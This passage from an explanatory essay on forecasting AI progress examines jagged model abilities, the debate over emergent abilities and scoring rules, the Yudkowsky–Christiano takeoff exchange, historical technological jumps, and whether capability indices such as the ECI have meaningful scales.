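| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. Because these models solved at least one question in every family at least once, Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. However, one success in sixteen tries is weak evidence of ability, and the best model's results suggest the opposite. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across questions, it would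 have given sixteen right answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because it repeatedly failed the same few questions and got nearly all the others right every time. Its remaining weaknesses look more like fixed gaps in ability than occasional lapses. Across all 18 models, consistent and occasional failures each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little on vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and algorithms, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

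On this test, people were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on maths, while the models showed the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. People did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the hardest categories for models.

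That figure can't be applied to tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that look easy to people but cause models to make mistakes. Even on this test, the best models were more accurate on a single try than a person was. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, after the researchers had removed those that people often missed. Nobody gave people the same question repeatedly, so their consistency is unknown.

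### Predicting which questions a model will fail

*Humanity's First Exam* finds gaps by trial and error. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), that aims to predict where a model will fail. It rates how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are areas of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a basic arithmetic problem might have a low level for quantitative reasoning, while an Olympiad proof would have a much higher one.

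Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions, and then gave the questions to 15 AI models. A model's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, judged on questions that demand no higher level on any other dimension. In their simplified example with four dimensions, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question needs level 4 on the second dimension and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would suggest that the model will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

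Real models' profiles were uneven in a way that fits the explanation from training. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models had clear gains in logical and quantitative reasoning. More surprisingly, they also had clear gains on questions about what other people think, though there were only about 300 such questions.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict success by training a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the 18 demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They measured how often the predictor gave a question the model had got right a higher chance of success than one it had got wrong. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The predictors' average, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A model's average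 score does no better than guessing, because it assigns every question the same chance of success.

These results show that AI partly follows the human order of difficulty. People wrote the scales based on their own ideas of what makes a question demanding, and on most scales models did worse as the demand rose. So human difficulty helps predict AI performance across questions that require the same kind of ability. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to manage arithmetic before Olympiad proofs, but can't use the school curriculum to predict whether it will manage those proofs before or after counting mugs. Knowing that a test measures "reasoning" isn't enough to predict a score either. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one.

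ADeLe is seriously limited for forecasting because each predictor is trained on an existing model's answers. Each can predict which questions that model will fail, but not when a later model will pass them. The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and the best of them sometimes answered even the hardest questions correctly. ADeLe's dimensions also leave out visual perception, where Kelly and colleagues found most of the errors.

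### Uneven abilities can still rise steadily

People who extrapolate AI progress can accept nearly all of this evidence. Suppose AI scores 40 in maths and 10 in vision, and both scores rise by ten points a year. If the pass mark is 70, AI passes maths in year 3 and vision in year 6. The 30-point gap never closes, but a forecaster who extrapolated each score separately would predict both years correctly.

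A gap like this is also compatible with a single general factor, such as the capability number that Ho and colleagues gave each model. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the 18 dimensions, considers it inconsistent to hold both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. But a general factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes differences between tasks for the same model. In the example, next year's model is ten points better than this year's in both subjects, so one number captures the whole improvement even though the 30-point gap remains.

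The ADeLe Team's stronger objection to general factors is that the statistical methods used to find them detect only abilities that vary among the models tested. An ability that every model has, or that none has, contributes nothing, just as an exam question that everyone gets right doesn't help rank students. If no model in a study can control a robot's hand, the general factor from that study can't help predict when one will. According to the ADeLe Team, this is partly why earlier analyses disagreed about whether language models have one, two or three underlying abilities. A capability index can therefore rise in a straight line for years without providing any information about skills that its benchmarks leave out.

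This matters most for work that needs several abilities at once. In the example, AI becomes able to do a job that requires a score of 70 in both maths and vision in year 6. The average of the two scores reaches 70 halfway through year 5, so a forecaster who watched the average would expect AI to be able to do the job eighteen months too early. The error grows if the weakest ability also improves more slowly than the rest.

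The gap between a weak ability and a strong one may also be temporary. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the strict score on *Humanity's First Exam* rose by 32 points in vision and by about 12 in maths and algorithms. However, maths had less room to improve, and one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend.

Of the four meanings of smooth progress, the evidence rules out order, at least between different kinds of ability. It also removes the main reason to expect even spacing, because school grades are spaced by years of childhood, which need not match equal amounts of work for AI developers. AI could still pass exams at regular intervals, as it did in the shuffled history, but the school grades would not be the reason. Progress can still be continuous, since scores in maths and vision can each rise gradually however far apart they are. It can also still be predictable, but predicting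 it is harder, because a forecaster has to follow each ability separately and work out which ones transformative AI would need, including those that no exam tests.

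## The view that abilities can appear suddenly

If each ability improves gradually, a forecaster can extrapolate from earlier scores, whatever order the abilities come in. Some researchers doubt that abilities always improve this way. They think a model can fail completely at a task that a somewhat larger model does well, with no sign of the coming change in earlier scores.

Such a jump can have three causes. A model may acquire an ability only once it is large enough or has trained for long enough. Someone may invent a new method that shifts the whole trend, as the developers of reasoning models did in 2024. Or the ability may have been improving gradually, but the scoring rule gave credit only for completely correct answers. The cause matters because forecasters would have seen gradual improvement in advance with a better scoring rule, but they cannot use any score to foresee a method that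 has not been invented.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper plotted published scores for the leading language models of 2020 to 2022 against training compute. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near the level of guessing as compute grew, sometimes by several powers of ten, and then rose well above that level.

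| Task | Model | Parameters when the ability appeared | Training compute (calculations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
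| Word in Context, judging whether a word keeps its meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the last row of the table, its developers suspected its design and suggested trying another kind of network. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. A forecast that extended GPT-3's flat results to larger models would have been wrong, as would one based on its developers' diagnosis.

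Whether a method works can also depend on the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, improved results on mathematical word problems only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. A forecaster who had tested it only on smaller models would have concluded that it didn't work.

These thresholds vary between families of models, so a threshold found in one family is a poor guide to the threshold in another. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, which is nearly three times as large, did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

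### How a scoring rule can hide gradual gains

Suppose an answer is correct only if all ten of its steps are correct, and each step has the same chance *p* of being correct. The chance of a correct answer is then *p*^10.

| Accuracy on each step | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct answers | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Average number of wrong steps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

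The model seems to gain little as its accuracy per step rises from 70% to 80%, but it goes from failing most of the time to nearly always succeeding as accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. But the average number of wrong steps, in the bottom row, falls in proportion to the gain on each step.

A pass mark has a similar effect even when every question counts separately. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 65, and success on one question doesn't affect success on another. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly passes about 18% of the time. At 65% it passes about 54% of the time, and at 70% about 88%. Longer exams make the change sharper. With 400 questions and a pass mark of 260, improving from 60% to 70% raises the chance of passing from about 2% to about 99%.

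In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most reported jumps arise in this way. They began with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit) and falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss is ℓ per token, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), and it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with a probability of about e^(−*L*ℓ). Halving the loss therefore raises the accuracy to its square root. For a ten-token answer, a loss of 0.4 gives 2% accuracy, and halving the loss three times raises that to 14%, then 37%, then 61%.

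Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply 2-digit numbers and add 4-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which the original tests were too short to detect. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would have a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

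Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many reported jumps. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives full marks if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. This second rule can produce a jump even when the task involves no chain of steps. If successive models give the right option probabilities of 30%, 35% and 40%, and the leading wrong option 38%, 37% and 36%, their scores are 0, 0 and 1. When the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models using the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps deliberately in image-recognition networks. These networks improved steadily at reading single characters, but seemed to learn suddenly when they were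 given credit only for reading a whole set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss was improving while their scores stayed near chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives another example. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters added 3-digit numbers correctly 1%, 8% and 80% of the time. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. As the models grow, the gain per doubling in size rises from 6 to 19 points for the raw score but falls from 19 to 13 points for accuracy per digit.

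Berti and colleagues still think the reply claims too much. They point out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to mark arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, instead of 9724, has one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. They also think the BIG-Bench analysis defines a jump too strictly. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an "emergence score" of 8.5, below the cut-off of 100. They cite several tasks on which scores jump even with partial credit. One of these, translation from French to English, is not a good counterexample because it is scored by a measure called BLEU, which Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show can turn a small change in error rate into a large change in score.

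Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis. They did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because the developers kept those models private.

### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also measured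 the probability the models gave to the right answer, which can show partial progress, and found the same threshold.

Beyond the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so Du and colleagues found a point where progress begins, which is harder to forecast than steady growth but easier than a sudden leap to mastery. The threshold loss of 2.2 can't be applied to models trained on different text, because loss depends on the text. Loss alone also doesn't fully predict ability. Berti and colleagues describe two versions of a model that had further training in Basque, one with some English mixed in. Both became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but the version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no such gain.

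Chance may explain many of the remaining jumps. Developers usually train one model of each size, but the result depends partly on a random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, differing only in size and seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others could not, with few in between. The share of models that succeeded grew gradually with size.

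Suppose a successful run scores 90 and an unsuccessful one scores 10, and the chance of success rises steadily across four model sizes.

| Size of model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average score over many runs | 26 | 42 | 58 | 74 |
| Likeliest score for a single run | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Someone who trains one model of each size has about a 90% chance of seeing the score jump from 10 to 90 at some point, most likely between B and C, while someone who trains a hundred of each size will see the average rise in equal steps. Both observations are correct, since in the first case the smaller model did fail and the larger one did succeed. Zhao and colleagues found the two groups even when they scored models by loss. They also found that no model of the smallest sizes could generalise to longer sums, whatever its seed. This is a true threshold,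 but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different time in each run and earlier on average in larger models. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. When they copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. A scoring rule cannot explain that result, but the models were thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

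Sudden jumps in individual abilities seem to average out on broad exams. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks. None of the benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size, although some had waves and reversals. If a test draws on hundreds of skills and models acquire each at a different time, the total score can rise gradually even if each skill appears suddenly. Forecasters may therefore do well by following such a test, but it gives them little help in predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

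### Predicting a jump before it comes

A forecaster needs a warning sign that changes before the score does. Loss, the obvious candidate, does not predict scores well on most tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks for which earlier researchers had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, got worse as models improved, rose and fell, or showed no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered, as one test of common sense gave a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

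One remedy is to test for much rarer successes. Berti and colleagues describe a method called PASSUNTIL, which has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds. This can detect a tenfold improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000, which an ordinary test would score as zero both times. Its inventors tried it only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Another method trains small models directly on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and uses the size of that shift to estimate when ordinary models will acquire it. This method can forecast the ability in models with about four times the compute. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so that gives about ten months' warning.

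Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for partial understanding instead. They show a model an expert's written solution and record how highly it ranks each successive token. A model that can't solve the problem may still rank the tokens in a crucial step highly. Measures of this kind predicted accuracy later in training, after up to 18 times more compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. At the rate compute for frontier models is growing, an 18-fold increase takes a little under two years.

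The most precise forecasts so far concern very simple abilities. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern. This skill requires a component that looks back at the previous token. Models formed the component in almost exactly the same order as they learned the skill (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model could not learn the skill. Howe removed the false alarms by requiring more of the mechanism to be present. The method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, and nobody knows the precursors of original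 science.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, states that as of November 2026, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the other jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

### Smooth causes with sudden consequences

Even a jump that comes entirely from an all-or-nothing scoring rule can matter, because the same rule often applies in practice. A bank transfer won't reach the right account if one digit of the account number is wrong. If a job takes ten steps and nobody checks them, an AI system that is 90% reliable on each step fails at about two jobs in three. At 99% it fails at about one in ten, and an employer who had no use for the first system may want to use the second widely. The same is true of harmful work in which every step must succeed.

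The smooth quantity does help predict dates if the forecaster knows how many steps the work takes and how reliable it has to be. Suppose users want 80% of jobs done correctly, and the error rate per step, now 10%, halves every year. For a job of ten steps, success rises from 35% to 60% in year 1, 78% in year 2 and 88% in year 3, passing 80% early in year 3. For a job of 100 steps, success is still only 8% in year 2 and doesn't pass 80% until year 6. A forecaster who tracked errors per step could have worked out both dates at the start, while one who tracked only completed jobs would have had little to go on for the first two years.

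As in Karnofsky's example of heated water, the warning helps only people who know the level at which the sudden change happens. For most kinds of work, nobody has counted the steps or measured how reliably AI performs each one, and the steps are rarely independent.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a series of written conversations about whether very powerful AI would arrive suddenly. They agreed that its arrival could be fast and dangerous, but disagreed about what the years before it would look like.

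Christiano had defined his position in economic terms in an earlier essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected world output to double over some period of four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything on record. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse but already worth a lot of money. A leap from useless to transformative would require every developer to have missed a profitable step in between, which becomes less likely as more people compete to find one.

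Yudkowsky thought that the history of intelligence counted against smooth progress. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and broadly similar in design, yet humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees came nowhere near doing so. He accepted that something underneath is usually rising smoothly, such as the accuracy with which a model predicts text. But he objected that people find the right curve after the event, and that they can't use such a curve to predict which abilities will appear at which value. He also doubted that AI would transform the economy before a sudden jump in abilities, because regulation would keep it out of large industries such as housing and medicine.

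Christiano responded to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution did not select them for skill with technology. AI developers try to make each model useful, so they should achieve gains in usefulness along the way. In a later exchange he added that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff also predicts that earlier AI systems will have a limited effect on the world. Each increase in those systems' revenue is therefore some evidence against the sudden view.

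Their disagreement depends on how much an AI with only some of a scientist's abilities is worth. If half of the abilities are worth about half as much as all of them, growth would be gradual, as Christiano expects. But if most of the value depends on the last missing ability, AI may have little effect on the economy until it gains that ability.

Yudkowsky also appealed to new methods, as in his objection to Cotra's report. Astral Codex Ten compares such a method to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could by 1920. But Yudkowsky's argument for early dates did not depend on a breakthrough of this kind. He reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look hard for better ones and probably find them sooner.

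Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a question on which their near-term predictions differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave that an 8% chance, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In early 2022, Christiano wrote that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, and that he might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

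In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard, though neither solved the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had considered a gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so an observer who began by trusting them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the observer's trust in him would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

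The result shows that AI became good at competition mathematics sooner than either of them thought likely. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress was sudden. Gold is awarded for any score at or above a cutoff, and a year earlier a Google DeepMind system had finished one point below it, though with much more time than contestants get. Someone who expected smooth but very fast progress could have thought gold likely, while someone who expected a sudden leap in the 2030s could have thought it unlikely. The medal also did not come with the sudden transformation that the two were really arguing about.

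### How often technologies jump

Past technological trends give a rough idea of how common large jumps are. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published an investigation of nearly 40 such trends, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of Atlantic crossings. The group measured how far each new record exceeded the last in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the longest bridge span had been growing by two metres a year and a new bridge added 200 metres, that would be a jump of about 100 years.

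AI Impacts found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons were the most extreme. They used a new physical principle and made several thousand years' progress in the energy released by a given weight of explosive. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was also among the ten, mostly because its builders decided to make a ship far larger than any before it. So large jumps have come both from new methods and from sudden increases in scale.

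Ten such jumps in nearly 40 trends, some of them centuries long, suggest that jumps are rare in any given year but happen now and then. The rate for a typical technology is probably lower, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people had suggested them as likely places to find a jump. Jumps are also more likely when earlier progress was slow. One ambitious project can then match a century of past progress, but in a field that improves as quickly as AI, a jump worth a century of progress would have to be enormous.

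The investigation found no jump of ten years or more in two well-known AI trends. The playing strength of the best chess programs rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, with a jump of about four years in 2008. AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, had an error rate less than ten years ahead of the trend, although that trend was based on only two years of earlier results. Reasoning models would not reach the ten-year mark either. Their lead of nearly two years over the old trend was enough to make a forecast wrong, but it is small compared with the jumps of centuries that the investigation was designed to find.

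## The view that capability has no scale on which to judge smoothness

To call AI progress steady, sudden or accelerating, we need some quantity to plot against time. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could define such a quantity in a way experts would accept, because the AI researchers he knew reacted so differently to the same results. One would call a new result huge and wonder how anyone could fail to see that powerful AI was close, while another would call it a minor advance.

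Cotra's 2020 report described the evidence each camp cited. Experts who expected transformative AI within a decade or two pointed out that AI could see about as well as people, understand written information and win almost any strategy game. Experts who expected a longer wait replied that AI needed far more data than people do, could not transfer what it learned to a slightly different setting, and reasoned poorly about causes. Open Philanthropy had technical advisers in both camps. Each camp could have accepted most of the other's facts. They disagreed mainly about which facts mattered, so another benchmark score would not have settled the dispute.

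Impressions can also conflict with an index. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step was possibly twice as large on the scale built by Ho and colleagues. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that their estimates for early models were unreliable. Gregory Lewis gives another explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026). He argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on such a scale, so there is no reason to expect the steps to match anyone's impressions.

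### Ranks, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps also stand for equal amounts. *Interval scaling* (2021), an explainer on psychological measurement, uses the usual example of temperature in Celsius. The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the difference between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin.

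| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than model A | Ordinal |
| Progress is steady, slowing or accelerating | Interval |
| Model B is twice as capable as model A, or capability is growing exponentially | Ratio |

Exam marks are a ratio scale for right answers but little more than an ordinal scale for mathematical ability. Six right answers are 50% more than four, but a pupil with six right answers isn't 50% better at maths than one with four.

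Lewis explains the difference by separating two links, one between the score and the trait that the test measures, and one between that trait and what people care about. Scores can rank ability even if both links are imprecise, because a higher score still makes higher ability more likely. But equal steps in score match equal steps in ability only if both links are almost as exact as a law of physics. For example, running speed has a ratio scale and faster footballers tend to be better, but a player who became twice as fast would not be twice as good at football.

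The value of an extra mark also depends on the task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would be transformative, and further improvement would matter less. Lewis compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts and squashes others. He refers to Lizka Vaintrob's earlier version of the argument, which concerned how designers assemble benchmarks from mixed tasks.

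Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks at nine levels of difficulty. Forty tasks are at level 5, fifteen each at levels 4 and 6, and five at each of the other six levels. If AI masters one level a year, its score rises by 5 points a year at first, 40 points in year 5, and 5 points a year at the end. The score jumps in year 5 only because the designer wrote so many tasks at level 5.

Forecasters often need more than a ranking. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, uses the ECI to argue that the company's progress had become much faster. That argument is valid only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level.

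### One record, two shapes

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since reasoning models appeared, while time horizons have grown exponentially. A reader might expect steady improvement from the ECI chart alone, or an explosion from the time horizon chart alone. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend, with the vertical axis stretched differently.

For example, Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises roughly in proportion to its capability number, so each additional unit multiplies the time horizon by about 40. The table applies this conversion to an imaginary model series that gains half a unit at each step.

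| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Gain in capability | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time horizon, as a multiple of the starting value | 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 253 |
| Gain in time horizon | – | 5.3 | 34 | 213 |

Progress is constant in the second row and explosive in the last, although both describe the same models. Whether progress is accelerating depends on which row measures capability.

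Lewis tests the time-horizon row with two real models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes (about 5 hours), and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes (about 12 hours). If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would have added 426 minutes of capability, more than the 293 added by all earlier work on AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. According to Epoch AI, the same update added 5 points on the ECI, about a fifth of the 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

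Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its measurement was very uncertain. Lewis also notes that at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the step was only 40% as large as all the growth before it. But the problem doesn't depend on this pair of models, because when a quantity grows by doubling, each doubling adds as much as all the previous growth.

One could accept this conclusion and blame intuition. Lewis takes that possibility seriously, since eyes and ears also compress large differences in brightness and loudness, but he replies that the same rule would then have to apply to people. A child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would improve by many powers of ten, so an AI a hundred times better than an average expert might still be far from the best human work. He suspects instead that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises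 exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential gains in time horizon.

The example is a strong argument against treating time horizon as proportional to capability, but it doesn't show that the ECI is any better. It also isn't an argument against using the logarithm of time horizon, as Epoch AI did before testing for acceleration. A time horizon that doubles every six months is accelerating on the original scale but grows steadily on the logarithmic scale, where only a shortening of the doubling time counts as acceleration.

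A forecaster can turn any record of continual improvement into a straight line by labelling each level of capability with the date when the best AI first reached it. Progress on this scale is always one year per year, however quickly or slowly AI improves. The scale keeps the models in the right order but doesn't measure how fast AI improves. A straight line on a capability scale is therefore evidence of steady progress only if there is an independent reason to trust that scale.

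### Where the index's intervals come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and treats a change in its slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. But it acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. It gives the example of time horizon, which, when the index was launched, roughly doubled with every 5-point increase in the index.

The index assumes an S-shaped curve, and the choice of curve determines how much capability a rise in score represents. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. The table shows the size of each step in capability under three possible curves, with the first step set to 1.

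| Rise in score | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: every extra mark counts equally | 1 | 0.65 | 0.3 | Slowing |
| S-shaped curve used by the ECI | 1 | 1 | 1 | Steady |
| Curve on which each unit removes the same share of remaining errors | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Accelerating |

Better data could sometimes rule out one of the curves. Chess organisers changed the curve behind their ratings because the old one predicted too few upsets. AI benchmark data are rarely good enough to rule one out. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues compared two curves, the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation in their scores and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8%.

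The choice of curve affects the ECI less than the table suggests, because the index combines many overlapping benchmarks. Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would mostly change small gaps between neighbouring models and leave the overall picture the same. He is more concerned that the index uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark and varies only its position and steepness. This means a rise from 88% to 95% always represents about as much progress as a rise from 27% to 50% on the same benchmark, whether the questions are about law or programming. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

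Chess ratings suggest a possible scale for capability, because they are closely related to a ratio scale. If a player's strength on that scale doubles, so do their odds of winning against any opponent. A benchmark can serve as the opponent, with each question as a game. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, twice the odds of a model that scores 33%.

Lewis grants that this could produce a real interval scale if the benchmarks were carefully chosen, but the scale would measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions. Even in chess, winning is not quite the same as skill. The best programs never lose to people, partly because they never make an obvious mistake, but few would call them infinitely better at chess.

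### Benchmarks that change with the models

Researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Lewis illustrates the problem with a deliberately bad index, a model's rank among all models released so far. If a company released one big improvement after a long wait, the index would rise by one place, but if it released the same improvement as a hundred small updates, the index would rise by a hundred places and progress would seem to have exploded.

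The ECI depends on which benchmarks people build, though not on the number of releases in this direct way. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year in maths and 5 in language, and an index that weights the two subjects equally rises by 7.5. If designers then write mostly maths tests, so that maths gets 80% of the weight, the index rises by 9 points a year. A forecaster would see a trend break although the pace of progress had not changed in either subject. The change in weights could also hide a real break, because if progress in both subjects slowed by a sixth at the same time, the index would still rise by 7.5 points a year.

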